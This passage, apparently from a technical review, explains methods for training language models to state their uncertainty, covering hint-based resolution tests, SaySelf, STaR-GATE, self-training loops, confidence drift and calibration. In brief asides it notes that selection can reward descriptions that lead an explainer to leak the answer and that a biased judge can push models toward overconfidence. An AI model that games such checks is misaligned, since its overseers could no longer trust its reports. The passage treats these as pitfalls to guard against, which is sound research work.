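| Answer | Where it comes from | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Correct solution | 8 | 15 |
| 30 | AB taken as 7.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | AB taken as 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 48 | AB correct, but no halving | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The answers also become less spread out, which researchers measure with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each answer. Entropy is 0 bits when all the answers agree and 2 bits when four answers are equally common. In the example it falls by 0.8 bits:

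- Without the hint: 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits
- With the hint: 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.05 bits

Extra text in a prompt can change a model's answers whatever the text is about, so the test needs a control. Suppose the model gets 9 of 20 right with an unrelated hint, "The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees". Then 0.05 of the 0.35 gain may have nothing to do with finding AB.

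Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of the gain. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 0.15, so the true gain is probably between 0.06 and 0.64. The real hint beats the unrelated one by 0.30, also with a standard error of about 0.15, which is decent evidence that the hint helps. With 100 samples of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.07.

The noise matters more when developers test many descriptions and keep the ones that pass. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 0.4 and a description passes if the model then gets at least 12 of 20 right. A useless description, which leaves accuracy at 0.4, passes 5.7% of the time. If the developers test ten useless descriptions, the chance that at least one passes is 44%. Retesting the descriptions that passed with fresh samples would eliminate most of the useless ones.

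The test has to measure accuracy as well as entropy, because entropy can fall even when the answers are wrong. If the hint wrongly stated that AB equals DE, the model might answer 12 every time, which would give an entropy of zero but no correct answers. Developers therefore need problems with known answers.

The hint doesn't fix the three answers of 48, because they come from forgetting to halve the product. A second test could start from the prompt with the hint included and check whether "I don't know the formula for the area of a triangle" describes what the model is still missing.

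### One round of training

According to the abstract of *Diagnostic Uncertainty*, the model trains repeatedly on its own sampled descriptions, using only those that satisfy both conditions. The abstract doesn't specify the models or tasks, the threshold for a significant improvement, the number of rounds, who supplies X, or how the researchers decide what comes earliest. So the steps below are a reconstruction of how one round could work.

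1. Sample 20 answers to each question and record their accuracy and entropy.
2. Sample ten descriptions of what the model lacks.
3. Obtain the information that each description asks for and add it to the prompt.
4. Sample 20 new answers for each description and compare them with the first 20.
5. Among the descriptions that raise accuracy enough, keep the one whose X comes earliest.
6. Fine-tune the model to produce the surviving description when it sees the question.

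For step 5, a developer with worked solutions could reveal them one step at a time and find the first step that raises accuracy. Without worked solutions, a second model would have to judge where each description belongs in the reasoning, which adds another source of error.

The model generates the candidate descriptions, and its answers determine which one is chosen, so nobody has to write an ideal description. This takes more compute than Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. With these numbers, 1,000 questions require 220,000 answers, compared with 10,000 for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The fine-tuned model can then write the descriptions for another round.

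The evaluation repeats the resolution test. The trained model's descriptions led to 8% higher accuracy and a 20% larger reduction in entropy than descriptions from prompting alone.

The abstract gives no margin of error and doesn't specify whether the 8% is relative. If prompted descriptions brought accuracy to 50%, the trained ones brought it to 54% if the 8% is relative, or 58% if it means percentage points. Prompting is still a sensible baseline, because a prompted model can already produce plausible sentences about what it lacks. The result suggests that training makes those sentences modestly more accurate. But the evaluation measures the same thing that the training selected for, so any trick that got through the selection would also raise the score. How much the result shows depends largely on where the supplied information came from.

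### Finding the gap in the model's disagreements

Sampling descriptions and testing them all takes a lot of compute. Looking at where a model's answers disagree is a way to find candidates with less compute. If some attempts use 6 for the length of AB and others use 7.5, that length is an obvious candidate.

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into training data. They took 90,000 questions from HotpotQA and sampled 100 reasoned answers to each from Mistral 7B. They grouped similar answers, picked one from each group, and had GPT-4 compare these and summarise, in the first person, why Mistral was uncertain. They then fine-tuned Mistral to give an answer, this explanation and a confidence from 1 to 10 in a single response.

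One question was when the town that contains the Howard Centre was founded as a garden city. Some sampled answers put the centre in Letchworth, founded in 1903, some in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920, and a few in Cambridge. The trained model wrote that it was uncertain about the centre's location and that this led to different founding years. A reader can then look up where the shopping centre is, which is easier than checking the history of three towns.

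Xu and colleagues didn't test whether supplying the location would improve the answers. They measured faithfulness by having GPT-4 compare each explanation with newly sampled answers and score it from 1 to 10. The trained model scored 8.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 6.5 for the original model when asked to explain its confidence. The trained model had the highest score on five of six datasets. The exception was a set of true-or-false questions, where it scored 5.5 and the original model scored 5.9.

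GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. But GPT-4 also wrote the explanations that the model learned from, so its ratings may be biased towards their style. Kirchhof and colleagues later found that when a judge model rated summaries directly, its ratings did not separate good summaries from almost-good ones. The scores probably show that the explanations mention the right disagreements, but finding out whether those disagreements cause the errors requires supplying the missing information.

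The training data also exclude every question that the model got wrong in all 100 samples, because Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid training it on incorrect answers. The model therefore saw no explanations of what it was missing on these questions, where users most need them.

The explanations seemed to improve the confidence scores. On a dataset about hallucinations, the average gap between confidence and outcome was 0.27 with explanations in the training data and 0.43 without them. The paper calls this gap expected calibration error, but it averages over single answers rather than groups of answers. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.48, so these figures aren't comparable with the expected calibration errors in other papers.

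*SaySelf* ended with reinforcement learning, using the reward 1 − 2(outcome − confidence)². This is the Brier penalty with no bonus for being right, but the model didn't learn to give wrong answers deliberately. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 37% before the reinforcement learning and 36% after, perhaps because the training took only about an hour. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and on the stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to give true explanations.

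Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, used disagreement among a model's answers to diagnose its uncertainty without training it. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, classified the disagreement as coming from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. The prompt attributed the ten answers to a fictional person called Tom because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

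For example, a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 sometimes answered Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen. Both are right, because Meighen replaced Borden that July. The question needs a more specific date, and the model isn't missing any facts.

To check the diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified each question and sampled again. If ambiguity was the cause, clarification should reduce the disagreement. For Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous questions, entropy fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28% where it was both, and 24% where it was a knowledge gap. This is the expected order, and it held when Llama diagnosed its own answers. The differences are small, though, and for GPT-3.5 on school science questions the three figures were 28%, 24% and 24%.

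Part of each fall in disagreement would have happened without any clarification. The researchers selected questions whose first ten answers disagreed a lot, and some of those batches were unusually varied by chance, so a second batch would agree more on average. The same bias can affect a resolution test if developers choose questions by their first batch of answers and then reuse that batch as the baseline. They can avoid it by sampling a new batch for the baseline.

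*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfuseBench, a benchmark of questions that are hard because documents are missing, because the question is ambiguous, or because the model isn't capable enough. Models tended to attribute their difficulty to ambiguity when the real cause was their own limited capability, and weaker models did so more. A model trained to imitate its own unfiltered diagnoses would learn the same bias. A resolution test would catch many of these errors, since clarifying a question that was already clear shouldn't help much.

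*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds another source of disagreement, the randomness of sampling. To isolate gaps in knowledge, it keeps the question and the sampling method fixed and compares several slightly different fine-tuned versions of the model. If their answers differ, the training data probably didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The sources still overlap, because an ambiguous question also makes sampling more variable. This method doesn't produce a statement of what the model lacks, but it could help developers choose questions for testing whether the model can give one.

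### Who supplies the missing information

A resolution test needs someone to turn "I don't know how to find AB" into an explanation of how to find AB. If that explanation contains the answer, almost any description of what the model is missing will pass, and training will favour descriptions that lead the explainer to include the answer.

A human expert with a worked solution could write a suitable hint, but not for hundreds of thousands of descriptions. A stronger model could write them quickly, but if it receives the problem, it may solve it and include the result in the hint. If it receives only the description, it can't solve the problem, but it may misunderstand what is missing. Nan and colleagues tried two ways to supply hints automatically for difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. In the main experiment, o1-mini named the missing concept and a web search tool retrieved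 a short passage about it. In another experiment, o1-mini wrote the passage itself from the name of the concept alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the target model received the passage.

| Subject and model | Web search | Written from the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, Llama 3 8B | 28 → 35 | 28 → 36 |
| Physics, GPT-3.5 | 39 → 43 | 38 → 43 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 30 → 72 | 36 → 50 |
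| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 31 → 36 | 31 → 35 |
| Chemistry, GPT-3.5 | 42 → 50 | 40 → 41 |
| Chemistry, GPT-4o | 37 → 74 | 35 → 35 |

GPT-4o's accuracy in chemistry doubled with web search but didn't change with the written passages. Web pages may explain the concepts better, and GPT-4o may be better than the older models at using a long passage. But the questions come from a public benchmark, so the search may also have returned some of them with their solutions. Nan and colleagues don't describe checking for this or using an unrelated passage as a control. Until someone does both, the smaller gains are the safer guide to how much naming the right concept helps.

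The samples were also small. When o1-mini was both the target and the diagnostician, its accuracy in chemistry rose from 52.17% to 56.52%. These percentages match 12 and 13 correct answers out of 23, so the gain was probably one question.

One of their chemistry examples shows how a passage can help without giving the answer away. The question is which of four molecules have sp² hybridization, a particular arrangement of electron orbitals, around the central atom. Without the passage, the model's ten attempts were split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four different answers, and three attempts were right. The passage explained how to count the groups of electrons around an atom and which number corresponds to which arrangement, but it didn't mention any of the four molecules. With the passage, the model got eight of ten right, and the entropy of its answers fell from 1.85 to 0.72 bits.

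For simpler questions, the missing fact may nearly give the answer. Another question was about the order of energy changes in a flashlight, and the model was split between "electrical, chemical, light" and "chemical, electrical, light". The diagnosis was that the model was missing the fact that a battery stores chemical energy. Supplying that fact rules out the first option. The diagnosis is reasonable, but passing the test shows little when the hint nearly determines the answer. The test is most informative for problems with several steps, where the missing fact is far from the final answer.

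Legal questions from the same benchmark show why entropy is a poor substitute for accuracy. With written passages, Llama 3 8B's entropy fell from 1.35 to 0.67, while its accuracy rose only from 18% to 23%. The passages made the model answer much more consistently, but most of its answers were still wrong.

A resolution test can also reject a description that is true. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 physics and chemistry questions and found that the model still got 23 wrong after reading the passage, mostly because of faulty logic or slips in long calculations. For one problem about acidity, the diagnosis was "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions". Across the ten answers, the model had confused moles with concentration, misidentified the limiting reagent, misused formulas and made arithmetic errors, and no short passage could fix all of these errors. The researchers count these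 cases as correct diagnoses of gaps that information alone can't fill. They may be right, but then the only evidence for the diagnosis is that it sounds plausible. It is probably better to leave such descriptions out of the training data, because a heading that covers four different mistakes doesn't tell a reader much about which step to check.

To catch hints that give away the answer, developers can search each hint for the final answer, though this misses hints that only imply it. They can also show another model the hint and the answer options without the question, and reject the hint if that model does better than chance. A third check is to reuse the hint on a version of the problem with different numbers. For example, "The triangles have the same shape" still helps if BC is changed to 12, but "AB is 6" does not.

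*StreamDuo* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in training. The system comments live on video games it hasn't seen before, and a commentator model can ask a research agent who or what is on the screen. To decide when asking is worthwhile, a frozen copy of the commentator model computes the probability of a human commentator's next line, with and without an ideal answer to the question. A large difference marks a moment when the model should have asked. The difference is small if the model could already produce the line or if no answer would have helped, as with remarks about tactics. The researchers rename the characters at random in every clip, so the model can't rely on names it has memorised. They also mix wrong names into the supplied answers and sometimes leave the right one out, because a real research agent makes such mistakes.

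Removing information from a prompt gives developers a known gap to check a model's inquiries against. For their benchmark, Liu, Peng and colleagues take a question and the documents that answer it, then hide a document or obscure part of the question. Another model compares the two versions and writes an inquiry that would recover the missing information. They also train models to write better inquiries with InteractDPO, a form of preference training on the model's own outputs. However, a gap in the prompt may not resemble a gap in the model's knowledge.

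### Questions to a user

A model can also say what it is missing by asking a clarifying question, usually about the user. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to ask better questions, keeping those whose replies helped. For training, they used 500 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and 100 invented people with detailed biographies. Each round had five steps.

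1. GPT-4 sees the request and the biography and writes an ideal personalised response. It does this once, before the first round.
2. Mistral sees only the request and asks up to three questions. Another model plays the user and answers from the biography. They hold ten such conversations for each pair of request and person.
3. The original Mistral computes how probable the ideal response is after each conversation, and the researchers keep the best of the ten.
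4. The current Mistral writes its own response to that conversation.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original Mistral on the selected questions and on the response from step 4.

Step 3 is a resolution test that takes less compute, because the model computes the probability of a known good answer instead of sampling 20 new ones. The original model does this in every round, so the scores stay comparable across rounds. The model playing the user, which supplies the information, never sees that answer and so can't leak it.

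After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's for 72% of requests. When other models simulated the user, the best figures were 65% and 62%. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3 8B filled every role, including GPT-4's, and the win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the ideal responses. Training may therefore not require a much stronger model.

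Andukuri and colleagues also ran a control comparable to an unrelated hint, in which the simulated user answered from a random other person's biography. The ideal response still became more probable over the rounds, but it remained much less probable than with the right biography. So some of the benefit was general, and the rest came from information about the user.

It is less clear how much the questions themselves improved. When the original model wrote the responses, the trained model's conversations beat the original model's in 57% of comparisons after two rounds and in 50% after three. Most of the 72% seems to come from learning to use the replies, which the original model did badly. The resolution test for a model that describes its own gaps therefore measures two abilities at once, and an accurate description can fail the test because the model uses the reply poorly.

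One further variant, trained only on questions, lost the ability to respond and kept asking more. Another was trained on GPT-4's ideal responses instead of its own. Those responses used details from the user's biography that no question had brought up, so the model learned to invent facts about the user and ended up no better than the original model.

Later work on asking questions, including *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) and *Socratic Students* (2025), cites *STaR-GATE*. Some of the newest methods use reinforcement learning on problems with a piece removed. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) gives one reward for identifying the missing information and another for solving the problem after receiving it. The first reward shrinks by a constant factor for every turn the model takes before asking. If the factor were 0.8, asking at once would earn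 the full reward, and asking after three turns would earn about half. This reduction is meant to correct models that notice a problem early but carry on anyway. Like *Diagnostic Uncertainty*, the method favours early descriptions, but here "early" refers to when the model asks rather than where the gap lies in the reasoning.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a model for asking about a missing premise, giving an answer conditional on it, or declining to answer, instead of making up a value. Models from several families improved on problems with missing premises and stayed competitive on ordinary ones. But training stops once the model asks for the premise. Nobody supplies it, so the method never checks whether the model could have used it. The benchmark also scores responses with the same categories that the reward uses.

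An agent that often asks questions can still fail to ask for the information it needs. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks such as bookings for users who leave out details. In one benchmark, when the researchers hid an identifier that the user had given, the trained agent already asked about it in 76% of cases, and 94% of those requests recovered it. Hidden identifiers accounted for only about one point of a 12.7-point loss in success. The agent mostly failed because it failed to identify which requirement of the task was still unresolved. Giving the agent extra reward for asking did not change its success on new tasks, even when the reward was limited to questions that recovered a hidden value. The extra reward gave a different signal from the ordinary task reward in only 2% to 7% of groups of responses, too few to teach the agent much.

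## Repeating the training for several rounds, and how confidence drifts

After one round of training, the model writes better descriptions, so developers can use it to write the examples for the next round. Suppose they sample ten descriptions of what the model lacks for each question, and each has a 5% chance of passing the resolution test. About 40% of questions then yield at least one usable description. If training raises the chance to 20%, about 89% of questions do in the next round.

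This loop comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which taught GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason. The model writes out its reasoning, the researchers fine-tune it on the reasoning that ends in a right answer, and the new model writes the next set. GPT-J started below 1% accuracy on two-digit addition. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits.

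Each round of training changes the model, so a description of its uncertainty that was accurate before the round may be inaccurate afterward. Good reasoning doesn't have this problem, because its quality doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

### The choices in each round

Developers first choose which model to fine-tune in each round. Zelikman and colleagues generated each new dataset with the latest model but always fine-tuned the original one, to avoid overfitting. *STaR-GATE* did the same when training a model to ask clarifying questions. Restarting from the original model prevents errors from building up in the parameters, but errors can still pass between rounds through the data, which the latest model writes.

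Restarting from the original model also affects which model's confidence the labels should describe. If training covers both the answer and the hedge, the original model learns the latest model's answers along with the hedges, so the hedges can still match the answers. If training covers only the hedge, the restarted model roughly keeps its original answers, and labels measured on the latest model may be wrong for it.

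Each round of training can use new questions or repeat the same ones. For addition, Zelikman and colleagues drew 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 in each round, but for common-sense reasoning they reused the same 9,741 questions. Reuse is riskier when the labels are about uncertainty. A model tends to answer a question more consistently after training on it, so labels from a second round on the same questions would overstate how consistent it is on similar questions it hasn't seen. With 6,000 questions and three rounds, using 2,000 new ones each time is probably better.

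Developers can keep old questions, worked solutions and hints indefinitely, but they need to check old descriptions before using them in another round.

### Why old labels go stale

Suppose the original model dates the bridge to 1912 in 70% of samples and to 1915 in the rest, so the training example uses "likely". If three rounds of training cut the entropy of the model's answers by 60%, the share of 1912 rises to 93%. If "likely" has a decisiveness of 0.65, its faithfulness falls from 0.95 to 0.72, and the right hedge under Faithful Uncertainty Tuning becomes "certain".

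Statements about missing knowledge also become outdated. If the model learns to find AB during training, "I don't know how to find AB" becomes false, and the hint that once helped makes little difference.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models only to predict an aspect of their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. Every trained model predicted itself far better than before, but scoring its predictions against its behaviour before training overstated its self-knowledge. A fair test measures the model's behaviour again after training and scores the predictions against that.

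Some kinds of evidence about a model's confidence stay more reliable through training than others. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took six methods of estimating confidence, most of them fitted to a base model's activations or reasoning, and applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning with tools. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of the worst-affected method fell from 0.745 to 0.491, about chance level. Three other methods also got worse, one barely changed and one improved. Agreement among five final answers, all sampled from the same reasoning, predicted correctness about as well after training as before. Developers who take labels from a probe, as Xi and colleagues did, should therefore refit it each round, while those who use repeated sampling only need to sample again.

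Sampling again takes compute, so developers could instead correct the old confidence values. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a method that keeps values from earlier training steps. At each step it fits two bell curves to the values, one for answers that are probably right and one for those that are probably wrong, and uses the curves' averages to shift older values into line with current ones. This corrects a general rise in confidence, but it would miss a change on a single question, such as the model switching its answer from 1912 to 1915. Developers could also retest 100 randomly chosen old descriptions and relabel the whole set if many fail.

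Stale labels may do less harm than this suggests. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models are trained to explain themselves, their explanations track changes in their behaviour even when the training labels stay fixed. Developers can learn whether that holds for descriptions of uncertainty only by measuring the new model.

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds all the labels in every round. The current model attempts each mathematics problem several times, and the correct solutions become examples of reasoning. Every solution, correct or not, also becomes an example of self-assessment, in which the model must say whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". The paper compares three rounds of this method with training on correct solutions only.

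| Model | ECE before | ECE, right solutions only | ECE, with self-assessment | AUROC before | AUROC, right solutions only | AUROC, with self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
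| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

In Yeom and colleagues' results, training on correct solutions caused a large rise in ECE for only one of the six models, though they write that it consistently damages calibration. The benefit of self-assessment is clearer, since every model had a higher AUROC with it than with training on correct solutions, and four of the six had a lower ECE. The gain in calibration didn't always carry over to other problems. Qwen3 8B's ECE rose from 0.215 to 0.364 on grade-school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data.

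### Five rounds of training on a model's own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how a model's confidence changes when it is trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered answers. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions once each. They then fine-tuned it on those answers for two epochs (passes through the data), and the resulting model answered the questions in the next round. They ran the loop with three random seeds and tested every model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

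The original model got 57% of these questions right with an average confidence of 96%. Any change that lowered its confidence would look like an improvement, so the researchers first calibrated it with temperature scaling and applied the same temperature to the later models. They measured drift as average confidence minus accuracy at that temperature.

| | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
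| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy. The entropy of the model's answers to the training questions fell by 60% between rounds 0 and 4, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

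The most confident answers also became less reliable. The most confident fifth contains only 120 questions, so the fall of 6.7 points could be partly chance. Average precision, which measures ranking with extra weight on the most confident answers, is better evidence because it fell by more than the margin of error with all three seeds.

The practical damage after five rounds was small. ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 after refitting the temperature to the correct answers.

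### Where the extra confidence came from

Training on its own answers doesn't have to make a model more confident. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability the model gives to answer *y*. Training on *y* moves the parameters in the direction that raises log *p*(*y*). If the model samples answers exactly according to *p*, the average direction is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so training on sampled answers doesn't, on average, move the model toward either answer. In the bridge example, suppose a single internal score determines the probability of each date. Training on a sampled 1912 raises the score in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and training on a sampled 1915 lowers it in proportion to 0.7. Since 1912 comes up 70% of the time and 1915 comes up 30%, the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

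Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two ways their loop departed from this ideal, mainly training on each answer twice. Each question had only one sampled answer, so a model that memorised it completely would become certain of 1912 in 70% of runs and of 1915 in the other 30%. Average confidence in 1912 over many runs would still be 0.7, but each individual model's confidence would be either 0 or 1. A second pass moves the model further toward those extremes.

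The other cause was truncated sampling. The loop used a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95 and drops the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the software always picks it, and the model never trains on the alternative. The share of steps with only one token left rose from 73% with the original model to 90% after five rounds, because the model had become more confident.

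Under the standard loop, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy from one round to the next. Without truncation it kept 85.6%, and with a single pass through the data it kept 94.4%. To check whether a single pass was better only because it involved less training, the researchers also trained for two passes on half of the answers, which takes the same number of steps. The model then kept 88.1%. With a single pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat over the rounds, at 0.292 nats in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4. The researchers ran this last version only once, but the result is consistent with the argument.

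Entropy on the training questions stayed steady in the same run, but confidence on the multiple-choice test drifted, ending 7.3 points *below* accuracy.

### What the remedies do

Sumit and colleagues also tested remedies other researchers had proposed, mostly for model collapse. In model collapse, repeated training on generated text narrows a model's output until rare content disappears and performance falls. The table gives averages over three seeds after five rounds. The last column uses a new temperature for each round, chosen without using any correct answers.

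| Training | Drift | AUROC | ECE, original temperature | ECE, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Single pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Ignore tokens with probability above 0.9 | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Bonus for higher entropy | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two untruncated answers per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
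| Half of the answers replaced by correct ones | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Training for a single pass, ignoring confident tokens, and adding the entropy bonus each kept confidence close to accuracy, but none raised AUROC by more than chance could explain. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, improved discrimination but left the model underconfident, as did training on two different answers per question. Replacing half the answers with correct ones, a standard defence against collapse, left confidence 19 points below accuracy. Without the initial calibration, this method would have looked like a success because it lowered the model's raw ECE by 0.072.

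Another proposed remedy is to train only on the answers the model is most confident about. In a single run, this left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, while training on a random half of the answers produced almost no drift. The result fits the explanation above, because the filter selects the answers with the least entropy.

The last column of the table shows the results of label-free recalibration. For each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original. For every method in the table, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted to correct answers. Combining focal loss with this recalibration fixed both problems, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.699 for the standard loop.

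The method assumes that the model's accuracy stays about the same as at the start. That was true here, but many training loops filter for correct answers to raise accuracy. If accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, the model should be more confident than the original, and matching the original's entropy would make it underconfident.

### From answers to descriptions

Sumit and colleagues trained on short answers without descriptions of uncertainty, so we can only infer how their results apply to descriptions. That inference is fairly safe for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, because its examples contain the answer as well as the hedge, and repeating an example trains the model on both again. The choice of hedge would probably sharpen too, so a model that varied between "likely" and "quite likely" might settle on one for no good reason.

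Recomputing the labels each round would not stop this drift. Suppose accuracy on a group of questions stays at 70% while the model's consistency rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Labels recomputed from the new consistency would teach the model to state 93% confidence. Its descriptions would be faithful in every round, but it would end up 23 points overconfident. With the old labels, the model would have stayed calibrated, but its stated confidence would no longer have matched its consistency.

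Developers who want both have to stop the answers from sharpening. They can fit each answer once and sample without truncation, neither of which makes training more expensive. They can also train only on the description, excluding the answer from the loss, although the results in *Strangers to Themselves* suggest that the answers may still change slightly.

The closest evidence on wording comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They studied training in which one copy of a model is given the solution and teaches another copy that isn't. They counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", in responses from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model used 182.5 of these words per response when it solved a problem unaided and 8.8 when it was given the full solution.

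Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55% to 20%, whereas fine-tuning on 800 correct unaided responses lowered it only to 51%. The model trained on the aided responses had learned to write as if it had the solution in front of it. Zelikman and colleagues used a similar shortcut, showing the model the right answer to questions it had failed and training on the reasoning it then wrote. In a loop meant to teach descriptions of uncertainty, examples written that way would contain too little doubt.

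Kim and colleagues also compared a teacher that stayed fixed with one that slowly followed the model being trained. The moving teacher shortened responses more and hurt performance more. They interpret this as a feedback loop, in which a more confident model becomes a more confident teacher. This is a reason to keep something fixed when training runs for several rounds, for example by starting each round from the original model.

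### Calibrating before, during or after the rounds

Confidence can rise over repeated rounds even when the model's parameters don't change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, commented on their own answers and revised them over several rounds. ECE tended to rise, and by the fifth round the high-confidence answers were less accurate. The study includes some fine-tuning on self-correction data, but its rounds consist of prompting, so the results show how a model's confidence responds to its own feedback and provide little evidence about repeated training.

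Huang and colleagues then tried calibrating once before the rounds, once after them, and in every round, each time with a learned temperature. According to the abstract, calibrating in every round gave the lowest ECE. In the results section and the conclusion, however, they favour calibrating once at the end and describe the ECE from calibrating in every round as still relatively high. For the weaker model, Llama 2 7B, calibrating before the rounds or in every round gave a higher ECE than not calibrating at all. The results section is more reliable, and it is consistent with Sumit and colleagues' finding that a temperature fitted at the start goes out of date. The final calibration should therefore come after the last change to the model, whether or not the model is also calibrated during the rounds.

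### How much further rounds can gain

Each round usually brings a smaller gain than the last. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of this pattern for a loop in which a model writes several responses, scores them itself and trains on the best one. They call an ordinary response the solver's and the selected one the verifier's. The gap *G* is the difference in average uncertainty between the two, where uncertainty is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own response.

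They assume that the gap drives learning, so both kinds of uncertainty fall at rates that depend on *G*, and the solver's falls faster. With a linear approximation, the gap after *t* epochs is

*G*(*t*) = *G*∞ + (*G*₀ − *G*∞)*e*^(−*rt*),

where *G*₀ is the gap at the start, *G*∞ is the gap that remains in the end, and *r* is the rate of decline. The remaining gap need not be zero, so a model can stop improving while it can still pick out responses better than its usual ones.

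Developers can use the formula to plan how long to train. They run a few epochs, fit the curve, and calculate when the gap will come within *ε* of its limit, which takes ln((*G*₀ − *G*∞)/*ε*)/*r* epochs. In one experiment with a small Llama model, the fitted rate *r* was 0.244. At that rate, half of the removable gap is gone after about three epochs and 95% after about twelve. Exponential curves also fit ten epochs of Phi-4-mini's training well, and the model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 30% to 45%.

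The theory is less suited to training a model to describe its uncertainty, because it counts lower uncertainty as higher capability. A model that only became surer of the same answers would appear to improve. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by also reporting accuracy. Repeated training on descriptions could use the same curve but define the gap as the difference in quality between the average description and those that pass the behavioural check.

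The quality of the verifier limits what repeated training can achieve. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed linear regression in which a model generates data, an imperfect verifier rejects some of it, and the model trains on the rest. They proved that filtering can help at first by removing noisy data, but that over many rounds the model converges on the estimate built into the verifier, whether or not it is correct. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but does not change the endpoint.

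Suppose a model's stated confidence is 30 points too low, and a judge that overlooks contradictions favours descriptions that are 10 points too high. If each round closes half of the distance to the judge's preference, the error goes from −30 to −10, 0, +5 and +7.5 points, and then approaches +10. Developers who measured progress with the same judge would see improvement in every round, so they would not notice that the model was best after the second round and then became overconfident.

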